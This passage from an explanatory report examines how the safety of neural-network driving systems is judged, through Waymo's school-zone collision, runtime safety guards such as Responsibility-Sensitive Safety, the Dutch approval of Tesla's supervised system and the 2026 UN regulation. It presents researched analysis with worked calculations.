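A regulator could widen the count to include violations and near misses, divided by the number of times each could have occurred. NHTSA moved toward this when it asked how many stopped school buses each Waymo car had encountered. But someone has to think of a hazard before they can count it. Before cars started passing stopped buses, nobody was likely to track how often Waymo's courtesy feature overrode a stop arm.

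### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child who ran across a street in Santa Monica, California, from behind a double-parked SUV. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) places the collision within two blocks of an elementary school during school drop-off hours. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries.

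Waymo said in a public statement that its car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo used a model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

This comparison is stricter than the one in Waymo's crash statistics. The average human driver includes people who are drunk, angry or looking at a phone, and Teoh and colleagues point out that beating that average doesn't make a car "safe". A Streetsblog USA headline made the same objection. Jonathan Adkins, who runs GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, complained of the opposite error in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. He said people expect robotaxis to be flawless while accepting the record of human drivers.

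The human driver in Waymo's model is attentive but starts at the same speed as Waymo's car. In a rough calculation where both brake at 8 metres per second squared, Waymo's figures imply that its car began braking about 3.2 metres before the point of contact, and that the model human would have begun about a quarter of a second later. If that human had already slowed to 10 miles an hour because there were children and double-parked cars around, they would have stopped about 70 centimetres short of the child, even with the same slower reaction.

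The software may well have reacted better than a person could, but Waymo's comparison covers only the reaction, and the car may still have been going too fast for that street. On 28 January, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had shown appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time. It is also examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave in school zones, whether they keep to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB is investigating too. Neither agency appears to have published its findings by early December 2026.

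Waymo's statistics presumably include the collision as one of seven that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected from human drivers. That ratio is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer for pedestrians overall, but it combines all streets and hours. Suppose one mile in 1,000 is near a school at drop-off time, and human drivers injure pedestrians there at five times their usual rate. Human drivers would then be expected to have about half a crash over those miles. A single Waymo crash there is consistent with its cars being much safer than human drivers or several times more dangerous.

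Speed would be a better measure. Waymo's cars record how fast they pass schools in the morning, and their sensors can measure the speed of the human drivers around them. Investigators could compare the two without interpreting any network or waiting for another child to run into the road.

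## A guard around the learned driver: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and parallel safety systems

Crash records reveal a dangerous fault only after people have been hurt. During the drive, a separate component called a runtime guard can check each action the driving network is about to take and block or replace it. If the guard is a short set of rules written by people, an auditor can read them even though nobody can read the network.

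*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) recommended this approach after a literature review and a series of workshops with Swedish automotive engineers. It suggested putting the neural network inside a "safety cage" because the industry's main safety standard relies on reviewing source code and on tests that exercise every part of it, and neither method works on a neural network.

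### Propose, check, override

Many times a second, the network proposes a path or a command, and the guard checks it against its rules, using distances and speeds from the perception system. If the proposal passes, the car carries it out. If it fails, the guard substitutes the nearest command that its rules allow, or hands over to a simpler system that slows or stops the car.

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, built a guard with five rules, covering obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. It treats each command as two numbers between −1 and 1. One is for steering, and the other runs from full braking (−1) to full throttle (1). For a red light, the guard first works out the highest speed from which the car can still stop:

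*v*_stop = √(2*bd*)

where *b* is the braking rate and *d* is the distance to the stop line, less a margin. It then sets an upper limit on the throttle-and-brake command:

limit = (*v*_stop − *v*) / *k*

where *v* is the car's speed and *k* is a constant that converts a difference in speed into a command. Suppose the line is 20 metres away, *b* is 4 metres per second squared, *k* is 5 metres per second and the car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour). Then *v*_stop is 12.6 metres per second and the limit is −0.47. If the network proposes light throttle, say 0.3, the guard replaces it with slightly less than half braking and leaves the steering alone. An engineer can later trace that braking to the red-light rule and check the arithmetic.

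### A formula for the gap to the car in front

The safe gap between two cars depends on what both of them do, because the car in front can brake at any moment. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), working at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, calculated this gap in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

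They wanted an alternative to proving safety by mileage, because they estimated that a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that its cars cause no more than one death per billion hours. They also accepted that no car can avoid every crash, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop the cars around it from hitting it. RSS therefore has a narrower aim, based on the legal duty to take reasonable care: the car should never cause a crash, and should allow for reasonable mistakes by others. Besides keeping a safe distance, it must not cut in recklessly or force its way through when it has right of way. It must take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

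For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

or zero if this comes out negative. The symbols are:

- *v*, the speed of the rear car
- *u*, the speed of the front car
- ρ (rho), the rear car's response time
- *a*, the most the rear car might accelerate during that response time
- *b*, the least braking the rear car commits to afterwards
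- *B*, the hardest braking the rear car has to expect from the front car

Take two cars at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can just as the rear car is speeding up. The rear car covers 15 metres in the half second at its original speed, plus 0.25 metres because it is accelerating. It is then travelling at 31 metres per second and needs 31²/8 = 120.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 30²/16 = 56.3 metres. The gap must be at least

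15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3 ≈ 79 metres

or about 2.6 seconds of driving.

When the gap falls below *d*, the situation is dangerous under RSS and the rear car must make a "proper response". During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*. After that it must brake at *b* or more until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped and the gap is still unsafe, it must not move off.

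The proof starts from the fact that two cars can't collide without the gap between them first shrinking to exactly *d*. By the definition of *d*, a rear car that responds properly from that moment can stop in time, as long as the front car brakes no harder than *B*. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe, so the proof holds for a drive of any length. When there are many cars nearby, the guard calculates the response to each one separately and applies the strictest.

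*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this part of RSS with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems that combine decisions with continuous motion. The paper also describes how to turn the verified model into Python code so that the proof still applies.

### What the proof assumes

The rear car is guaranteed not to hit the front car, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder than *B*. If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops in 11 metres less. A rear car that had kept exactly the minimum gap and braked at only 4 would hit it at about 34 kilometres an hour.

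People have to choose these values, and the safe gap depends heavily on them:

| Assumptions, both cars at 108 km/h | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 79 m |
| Rear car commits to braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 39 m |
| Response time of 1 second instead of 0.5 | 103 m |
| Front car might brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 90 m |
| Front car might stop instantly | 135 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values, because these determine how cautious every car has to be. Such a rule would be unusually clear, since anyone could read the numbers and argue about them, as investigators did with Uber's one-second braking delay. The values would also have to change with the weather, because a car on ice may be unable to brake at 4 metres per second squared, so the car would need a reliable way to detect ice.

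The proof also assumes that the hardware works and that the measurements are right. If the perception system reported a stationary lorry as moving at 30 metres per second, the guard would accept a gap of 79 metres when the car needs 135.

### Nvidia's parallel system

Nvidia goes further than trimming commands by running a second driving system beside the learned one. In January 2026 it announced software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA that drives under human supervision. Nvidia says an end-to-end network does the core driving while a "parallel classical safety stack" provides checks and redundancy. A diagram in Nvidia's Halos product brief (2025) shows a modular system with its own perception, prediction and planning, which produces a "fallback plan". The car's controls receive either that plan or a "validated" plan from the network.

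Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told an audience that when confidence is low, a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to "a simpler, safer guardrail system", according to TechInformed. In June 2026 Nvidia described its guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions, which always give the same output for the same input.

Confidence alone is a poor trigger, because a network can classify a dust cloud as an empty road with high confidence. Nvidia's diagram also includes "safety guardrails", so the evaluator probably checks the plan as well.

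The second system is a complete driver that someone also has to validate. It takes over on unusual streets, but it is the kind of driver Tesla abandoned because nobody could write enough rules for such streets. This matters less if the system only has to slow down and stop somewhere sensible, though it would matter more on a freeway, where stopping in a live lane is dangerous.

### Waymo's critic works after the drive

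Waymo's validation layer is a guard because it checks each path before the car follows it. Another component, which Waymo calls the Critic, instead reviews recordings of completed drives and flags poor driving, from broken traffic laws to uncomfortable braking. Waymo says the Critic examines millions of road miles a week and far more simulated ones.

Waymo says it generates a better action for each flagged event, trains the driving network on these corrections, and tests the result in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the problem has gone. The company releases the new version only after a separate safety review. The Critic also supplies rewards and penalties when the network trains in simulation.

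A guard can prevent a crash in the next second, but the network remains just as likely to propose the same mistake again. The Critic can remove the cause of the mistake, though too late to help the passengers in the car that made it. Such repairs take time, 56 days in the school-bus case, and retraining can cause regressions. A guard avoids that risk because it doesn't change the network's weights.

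Waymo builds the driver, the simulator and the Critic from the same large model, though it writes that without a good critic the driving network would be "grading its own homework". If that model never learned what a school bus's extended stop arm means, the driver might pass the bus, the simulator might leave out the stop arm and the Critic might not flag any error. But the Critic also has the recording of what happened next, so it might flag a child stepping out from in front of the bus, even if the driving network had not predicted one.

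### Shared blind spots

A guard that uses the network's own perception inherits the network's mistakes. The five-rule guard gets most of its information about the scene from the network it guards. Even its red-light rule becomes weaker when the network has low confidence that the light is red. In the Cruise crash, a guard using the car's mistaken tracking data would probably have classified the path ahead as clear and let the car move off.

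The usual reply is to give the guard other sensors. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues let their guard brake for any solid object that radar detects on the planned path, whether or not the network recognises it. In one simulated test, the guard stopped the car after the network accelerated toward a wall painted to look like open road. There is also some evidence from the Tempe crash, where Uber had switched off the car's factory emergency brake. That brake had its own radar, and in Volvo's later simulations it usually avoided the collision.

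Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent sensing systems able to detect any object. The arithmetic is attractive. Suppose each system dangerously misses something once in 32,000 hours. If the misses are independent, both systems fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours:

(1/32,000)² ≈ 1/1,000,000,000

About 96,000 hours of recordings without a miss would be enough to check each system, by the rule used earlier for crash-free miles. This is close to the paper's estimate of roughly 100,000 hours, compared with a billion hours or more for testing the whole car by driving it.

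But real sensors often fail for the same reason. If one miss in every 100 has a cause that affects both systems, such as dust thick enough to block both a camera and a lidar, they fail together about once in 3.2 million hours. That is 320 times as often as if their failures were independent. Radar helps because it can detect objects through fog and dust, but it can't read a traffic light, so the car may have only its cameras to detect a red light.

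### School buses and hand signals

A rule about distance covers only part of driving. When a school bus stops on the other side of the road with its stop arm out, the following-distance formula would let the car drive past because nothing is in the car's path. The RSS rule about limited visibility might slow the car, since the bus could hide a child, but the law requires it to stop. The formula also doesn't cover floodwater, because floodwater isn't a vehicle that might brake.

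Engineers can add a rule for school buses, but the guard must then rely on a trained perception network, because nothing else can identify a school bus and its extended stop arm from a camera image. The rule would still be worth having, because it would have dealt directly with Waymo's courtesy fault of 2025 if the network had detected the stop arm correctly.

A police officer's gesture is harder for a guard to interpret. The same raised hand can mean "stop" to one driver and "wait there" to another, depending on where the officer is looking and what has happened at the junction. Waymo says that the vision-language models it uses for such scenes are too slow for real-time control and process spatial information poorly. A guard that relied on one would also contain a network as hard to audit as the one it was checking.

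Guards can also compare different parts of the driving system. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks whether a model's planned path matches its written description of the manoeuvre. This could catch a model that describes a move to the left but plans a path to the right. It would not catch one whose description and path match but are both wrong.

### What guards did in simulation

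Two teams have tested guards on Fail2Drive, a set of 200 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Each route with a familiar hazard has a twin in which the objects look different or are arranged differently. The results below are for the unfamiliar twins. The driving score, out of 100, measures progress with deductions for violations. The success rate counts only routes completed cleanly.

| Driving network and guard | Driving score | Success rate |
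|---|---|---|
| TFv6 alone | 79.5 | 70.7% |
| TFv6 with the five-rule guard | 80.0 | 81.3% |
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.1 | 52.5% |
| SparseDriveV2 with RSS braking | 65.5 | 45.0% |
| SparseDriveV2 with a monitor of its uncertainty | 60.7 | 32.5% |
| SparseDriveV2 with AutoAgent0 | 81.6 | 85.0% |

The first two rows come from Patiño Idarraga and colleagues. With their guard, the share of routes with a pedestrian collision fell from 6.3% to 3.0%, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 15.0% to 7.7%. The guarded car also drove too slowly on 92% of routes, up from 72%, and ran out of time more often. On familiar routes, where the network already drove well, the guard lowered the success rate from 93.3% to 92.3%. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues took the figures for the unguarded network from a public leaderboard instead of running it themselves, so some of the difference may come from variation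 between runs.

The other rows come from *AutoAgent0* (2026), which found that an RSS guard made the car less likely to finish. The guard could only brake, and a car that stops behind an obstacle may never get past it. The five-rule guard avoids some of this by deferring to the network when it is already planning a route around the obstacle. The gap between 52.5% and 45.0% is only six routes out of 80, each driven once, so it could partly be chance. But all six existing or adapted kinds of guard that the team tried lowered the average success rate across familiar and unfamiliar routes.

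In a separate experiment in *AutoAgent0*, rule-based checks alone cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but the success rate fell from 63.4% to 60.0%. The success rate rose to 83.4% after the team improved the guard's perception and let a vision-language model choose recovery manoeuvres, such as reversing or going round, with the rules checking each one. It reached 90.3% when the simulator replaced the guard's perception with perfect information about the scene, so perception was still limiting the guard's performance.

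Collisions rose from 0.050 to 0.145 per route when the team added these recovery manoeuvres to get the car moving again, even though each manoeuvre had satisfied the rules. The language model also takes seconds to respond, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 14 metres every second.

### When the guard intervenes too often

A needless emergency stop can cause a crash, because the driver behind may not react in time. Suppose a guard checks the car's plan ten times a second and wrongly brakes hard in one check out of a million. It would do so about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would make more than 1,000 false stops daily.

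Correct interventions can be awkward too. In the motorway example, suppose another car pulls in 40 metres ahead at the same speed. Under the following-distance rule, the rear car must brake at 4 metres per second squared for just over a second, slowing from 108 to about 91 kilometres an hour. Many human drivers would only ease off the accelerator. Designers can reduce this braking by choosing less cautious values, but the proof then covers fewer situations.

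Designers can also give the guard more information. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a guard that could use the learned system's lane information made far fewer emergency stops, often releasing the throttle instead, because it could identify some supposed obstacles as outside the car's lane. The designers had to restrict which learned information the guard could use, since an error in the lane position might otherwise cause it to ignore a real obstacle.

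Another way is to pass a limit to the planner early enough for it to change its plan. When the same project tested this in a simulator where the planner could respond, the car completed 29 of 39 runs. In an earlier experiment, the planner reacted too late or not at all, and every run ended early.

Frequent intervention is also a sign that something is wrong with the network. In the *AutoAgent0* tests, the full system still triggered a recovery about once every 50 metres on routes designed to be difficult. A guard can hide such a weakness from anyone who watches only the car, as happened with Motional's planner and the cyclist. A company that logs each override can find these faults and use them in training.

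Guan and colleagues recommend that researchers report what triggers a guard, how often it intervenes, and how it affects progress, comfort and violations. Their 2026 survey found that public evidence for the safety of end-to-end driving still consists mainly of benchmark results, and that methods for formally verifying such large networks are much less developed. They note that robotaxi companies may have stronger unpublished evidence. Waymo and Nvidia describe their guards but don't say how often the guards intervene, how often they do so needlessly, or how many dangerous plans they let through.

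## The Dutch approval of Tesla's system: judging by tests

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for customers, making the Netherlands the first European country to approve the system. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them once they are on the road, but European authorities have to approve a system before customers can use it. RDW therefore needed evidence about a neural network in advance, and spent more than 18 months testing how the car drove and checking Tesla's driving data.

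### Driver assistance, by exemption

RDW calls the system driver assistance because a human has to watch the road and stays responsible for the car. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be ready to take hold of it. Sensors in the cabin check their eyes and hands, and a driver who keeps ignoring the warnings is temporarily locked out of the system. RDW judged the network, monitoring system and human together, so its approval is not a finding that the software can drive safely alone.

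Tesla's system does not fully meet UN Regulation 171, which contains the European rules for such systems. heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* reported that RDW instead relied on Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows exceptions for new technology. The technology must still be as safe as it would be if it met the rules. The approval applies only in the Netherlands until other countries recognise it or the EU votes to extend it to all member states. Ford also used Article 39 for BlueCruise, its hands-off system for motorways.

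Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's evidence file, argues that its network's way of choosing a path is "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". Tesla requested five exemptions, which would let the car:

- start manoeuvres such as lane changes by itself on motorways, without asking the driver to hold the wheel, as long as it can monitor the driver visually
- do the same on other roads
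- start a manoeuvre even if it has just warned the driver to pay attention
- corner harder than the regulation's limit on sideways acceleration
- in certain cases, exceed the speed limit it has detected in order to match the traffic

A learned system can obey limits like these, since a runtime guard could enforce them. Tesla's better argument is that the limits would stop the car from doing things it has learned to do safely. A tester can check that claim by observing the car's behaviour, without inspecting its network. None of the five exemptions concerns explaining how the network makes decisions.

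### A million miles in Europe

Tesla's staff drove 993,940 miles (1.6 million kilometres) in Europe using the system, and Tesla reports no collisions caused by the system's performance. The count would include any impact that changed the car's speed by at least 8 kilometres an hour within 150 milliseconds.

Collisions are rare, even over this much driving. At the rates Tesla gives for Europe, human-driven Teslas would have had about one such collision over the same distance and mix of roads. A system no safer than those cars would therefore have no such collision about 35% of the time. Trained Tesla drivers were also supervising and could prevent a collision by taking over.

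The fixed-route tests are more informative. Between June and November 2025, Tesla's drivers completed 611 runs on set routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen. Tesla says it had not trained the network on these routes. Each junction, crossing or traffic light counted as a test, and the car failed if the driver had to take over to keep it safe or legal.

| Type of test | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
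|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 73,230 | 572 | 0.8% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 47,474 | 161 | 0.3% |
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 846 | 2.5% |
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 191 | 7.1% |
| Keeping out of a bus lane | 1,329 | 95 | 7.1% |
| Motorway exit | 861 | 51 | 5.9% |
| All 24 types | 233,021 | 2,267 | 1.0% |

Tesla emphasises the 99% pass rate. The car failed a test about once every ten kilometres, over runs totalling about 22,900 kilometres. There may have been fewer takeovers than failures, because one takeover at a junction with a traffic light could count as two failures. Tesla classifies none of the failures as safety-critical, but when a driver takes over, nobody can find out what the car would have done next.

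Two of the exemptions rest on weaker evidence. To justify letting the car exceed the speed limit, Tesla examined 708 random moments when its European test cars were speeding. In 98% of the cases it analysed, the car was going no faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it. But Tesla included only moments with another vehicle nearby, so the sample can't show how fast the car goes on an empty road.

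For the exemption on inattentive drivers, Tesla found that only 2.5% of lane changes in North America came within seven seconds after a monitoring warning, but that share amounted to 13 million lane changes in two months.

### Crash rates and the weather

Tesla's largest body of evidence comes from its customers' cars in North America. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact, so a last-moment handover to the driver does not hide a failure. The table shows how many collisions per million miles set off an airbag or similar restraint from January to October 2025. The human-driven Teslas have safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

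| Type of road | FSD, North America | Human-driven, North America | Human-driven, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.117 |
| Arterial road | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.252 |
| Urban collector road | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.454 |
| Local road | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.619 |

FSD's rate is 40% to 69% lower than that of human-driven Teslas in North America, depending on the type of road. Compared with human-driven Teslas in Europe, FSD's rate is no better on motorways, and the small difference on local roads could easily be due to chance. Its rate is 43% lower on arterial roads and 16% lower on urban collectors.

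Comparing each type of road separately is sensible, because FSD does more of its driving on motorways, where crashes are rarer. But Tesla acknowledges that it can't control for weather, time of day or traffic density in this comparison. An invented example shows how much that could matter. Say that FSD and human drivers are equally safe, with 0.5 crashes per million miles in good conditions and 2.0 in bad ones. If owners use FSD mainly in good conditions, the overall rates might be:

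FSD: 95% × 0.5 + 5% × 2.0 = 0.575

human: 70% × 0.5 + 30% × 2.0 = 0.95

FSD would appear 39% safer without being safer in any conditions. Even if it were 20% more dangerous than a human in both conditions, its overall rate would be 0.69, still 27% below the human rate. Nobody outside Tesla knows the real shares. The bias could also make FSD look more dangerous than it is, for example if tired drivers switch it on at night.

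### What RDW tested itself

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, from June 2026, describes more than 1,000 test runs by RDW itself. RDW tested with its own equipment for over 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. At an average of 50 kilometres an hour, 3,000 hours would cover 150,000 kilometres, less than a tenth of the distance Tesla drove. That is far too little to measure a crash rate, but running its own tests let RDW choose situations that Tesla might not have chosen. RDW has published how much it tested, but not how often the car failed.

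For longer distances, RDW used Tesla's data. It checked how Tesla had collected the data, and its own data experts reviewed the statistics. In June, NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) reported that independent researchers considered the safety figures Tesla had given RDW misleading. RDW denied that Tesla had misled it, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026).

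RDW says it compared test cars running FSD in Europe with recent European Teslas without it. It has good reason to prefer European data, because it says the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable. If so, American crash rates are weak evidence about the system RDW approved, and the European test cars have driven too little to provide reliable crash rates instead.

More frequent events can provide some of the missing evidence. Tesla reports that automatic emergency braking activated 77% to 97% less often in its European test cars than in customers' human-driven cars. But the test drivers were professionals, and the emergency braking system may miss the same hazards as FSD.

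### Nine questions

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, wrote to RDW six days after the approval. ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) begins with a request for public evidence that the system makes roads safer than the emergency braking and lane-keeping features that EU law already requires. The other eight questions concern:

- how the monitoring system assesses whether hands are available, and what it does if the driver is holding a phone
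- how hands-off driving affects reaction times
- whether RDW had tested the system in other EU countries
- which version of Regulation 171 it had applied
- how it would monitor the system in use
- whether it knew of the American investigations into poor visibility and red lights
- whether it had tested the system at night
- how it had assessed the risk that drivers come to rely on the system too much over weeks or months

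In June, RDW answered the question about monitoring by explaining that Tesla has to report every month for now, instead of every year. It did not address phones, reaction times, night driving or the American investigations. RDW said it could not always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it. Tesla's file fills some of the gaps, with test driving in at least eight European countries and fixed-route results for different times of day. RDW does not appear to have published a fuller answer since. In September, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reported that Tesla had asked for its safety file to remain sealed.

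RDW's main safety claim also became weaker. In April it said that strict driver monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in June it said the system was "at least as safe".

The question about overreliance is the hardest to settle before approval. Tesla found that test drivers using FSD checked their mirrors and surroundings before lane changes at least as often as when they drove themselves. But watching the road was their job, and customers may be less attentive. RDW could observe customers only after letting them use the system.

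### Incidents since April

By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands, and RDW reported no "relevant incidents". At the average European rate for human-driven Teslas, that distance would produce about four collisions serious enough to deploy an airbag. The chance of none would be about 2%, so the record is encouraging evidence if "relevant" covers all such collisions. But RDW has not publicly defined the term, and may be leaving out crashes it attributes to the driver or to someone else.

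In late November RDW used different wording. TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026) reported that no relevant incident since April had required the authority to intervene. That would be true even if RDW had examined several incidents and taken no action. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) pointed out that Europe has no crash investigator like the American NTSB, which reconstructed the Uber crash in Tempe.

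### The European vote

About a dozen EU countries, most of them small, now allow the system. A committee of all 27 may vote on 15 December on whether to allow it everywhere. Approval needs the votes of at least 15 countries that together have at least 65% of the EU's population. *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported on 4 December that France, previously one of the main critics, would vote in favour. Germany's transport minister had already backed approval in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). If the vote fails, the national approvals will lapse after six months (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*).

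A yes vote by the committee would extend the approval, and ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* notes that the European Commission would then also have to propose changes to Regulation 171. The committee meets in private, so outside groups have no formal chance to question the evidence.

Under pressure from other governments, Tesla has already renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving and tightened its monitoring of drivers. It also lowered the amount by which drivers can set the car to exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, so where the limit is 100 kilometres an hour, the maximum fell from 150 to 110. The braking distance from 150 is 2.25 times the distance from 100, while from 110 it is 1.21 times. The permitted excess now resets to zero whenever the car starts, and drivers have to hold the wheel above 130 kilometres an hour. According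 to Jakobi, a Commission letter shows that everyone involved still thinks the system needs further technical changes before an EU-wide release.

### Testing the next version

RDW reviewed Tesla's changes in November and did not amend the approval. It concluded that they would not harm the car's driving or have unexpected effects, according to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). It could be fairly confident about the speed setting because anyone can read and test a 10% limit. A retrained network is harder to review, and RDW has not said publicly how much of the testing Tesla must repeat after retraining.

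Repeating the fixed routes for each release would be practical. The 611 runs took about 730 hours of driving, which ten cars could do in just over nine days at eight hours a day. Repeating the 1.6 million kilometres of general driving would take those cars more than a year.

A regression could still go unnoticed in the totals. If a new version made one extra mistake per 1,000 traffic lights, the failures would rise from 846 to about 880, a difference that chance could easily produce. But if nearly all the extra mistakes happened at a single light in Copenhagen, where Tesla completed 32 runs, anyone who compared the two versions light by light would spot the problem at once. RDW would need results for each light and each software version to do this, whereas Tesla's file combines six months of runs.

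Known routes also become less useful over time. If Tesla trained its network on them, the pass rate would rise even if the car drove no better elsewhere, so RDW would have to keep some routes secret. The 24 types of test leave out floodwater and police officers directing traffic by hand, both of which have caused trouble for Waymo. If an update made the car worse at either, RDW would probably find out from Tesla's monthly reports, after customers had run into the fault.

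## The United Nations regulation of 2026: auditing the manufacturer

RDW approved a system that a human driver has to supervise. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first worldwide rules for systems that do all the driving. The rules require the manufacturer to have its safety management audited and to set out a written argument, with evidence, that its system is safe. An auditor can examine both without interpreting the neural network, but still has to judge how far to trust the evidence about it.

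### Two legal instruments

The forum, WP.29, adopted two closely matching texts because its members have signed two agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement, under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

Regulation 185 will bind the EU under international law, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026). It is not yet in force, so no car can have an approval under it. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the regulation was expected to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do,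 the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

The June vote created the Global Technical Regulation, but the regulation doesn't change any country's law by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start adopting all or part of it, and to give written reasons if it can't. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules.

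Neither text covers driver assistance, as CTV News reported, so Tesla's supervised system remains under Regulation 171.

### What the manufacturer has to show

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, reviewed the draft clause by clause in comments to NHTSA. Most of the driving requirements are general. The system must drive at least as safely as "a competent and careful human driver", obey traffic rules and not cause collisions. A few are more specific, such as the requirement that after a collision the car stay where it is unless a police officer or similar official directs it to move. This would have prohibited the second movement of Cruise's car in San Francisco.

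The authority first audits the manufacturer's **safety management system**, meaning the people and procedures it uses to find risks, control its suppliers, approve releases and learn from incidents. Such an audit could have found Uber's main weaknesses before the Tempe crash, because an auditor can establish that a company has no safety plan or safety department without examining any software. But a company with good safety management can still train a network that fails to detect a pedestrian.

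The manufacturer must then show that its **tests are credible**. It has to combine simulation, track tests and driving on public roads, and show that its simulator behaves enough like the real world. It can do this by repeating a manoeuvre on a track and in the simulator and comparing the results. comma.ai's simulator, which did not tip the car forward under braking, would have failed such a comparison. The draft also requires records of the qualifications of the people who run the simulations.

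The **safety case** comes next. It breaks the general claim that the system is free of unreasonable risk into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. An independent reviewer must examine it, but the Alliance points out that the draft does not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company.

The authority assesses the safety case and may run its own **confirmatory tests**. Draft guidance summarised by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lets the authority choose scenarios inside the operating domain, at its edge or beyond it. If the car collides with something during these tests or the manufacturer's own road tests, the manufacturer must find the root cause. If the system contributed, the manufacturer must present evidence before approval that it has dealt with the cause. This is demanding for an end-to-end network, because a manufacturer can retrain the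 network until the collision no longer happens without learning why it happened.

Every car must also carry a data recorder. The British transport consultancy TRL says the recorder stores time-stamped markers showing whether the system was driving, and more detailed data around events such as collisions. According to Sidley, the manufacturer must provide the data in standard formats, with the information needed to interpret them. If a single network drives the car, the data would show what the car did but not why the network did it.

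**In-service monitoring** begins once the cars are on the road. Connected Automated Driving, a European information site, describes a duty to report "critical" and "significant" occurrences. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* indicates that collisions count as critical and that a failure to meet the driving requirements is also reportable. Driving past a loading school bus breaks a traffic rule, so a company should have to report it even if the car hits nobody.

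The European Commission is also studying measures that could reveal danger before a crash. In research summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), it used recordings of human driving that contain 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, comparing the distance to the vehicle in front would correctly identify the crash about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This measure would do little to reveal a car that passes school buses, because the road in front of such a car may be empty.

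### Learned software and its updates

The rules are technology-neutral, so a manufacturer has to meet the same requirements whether its engineers wrote the driving software by hand or trained a network to drive. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN working group consider adding requirements specific to end-to-end networks, which suggests that the rules contain none. Japan's paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists three concerns: outsiders can see little of how these systems reach decisions, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and investigators struggle to find the root cause of an accident.

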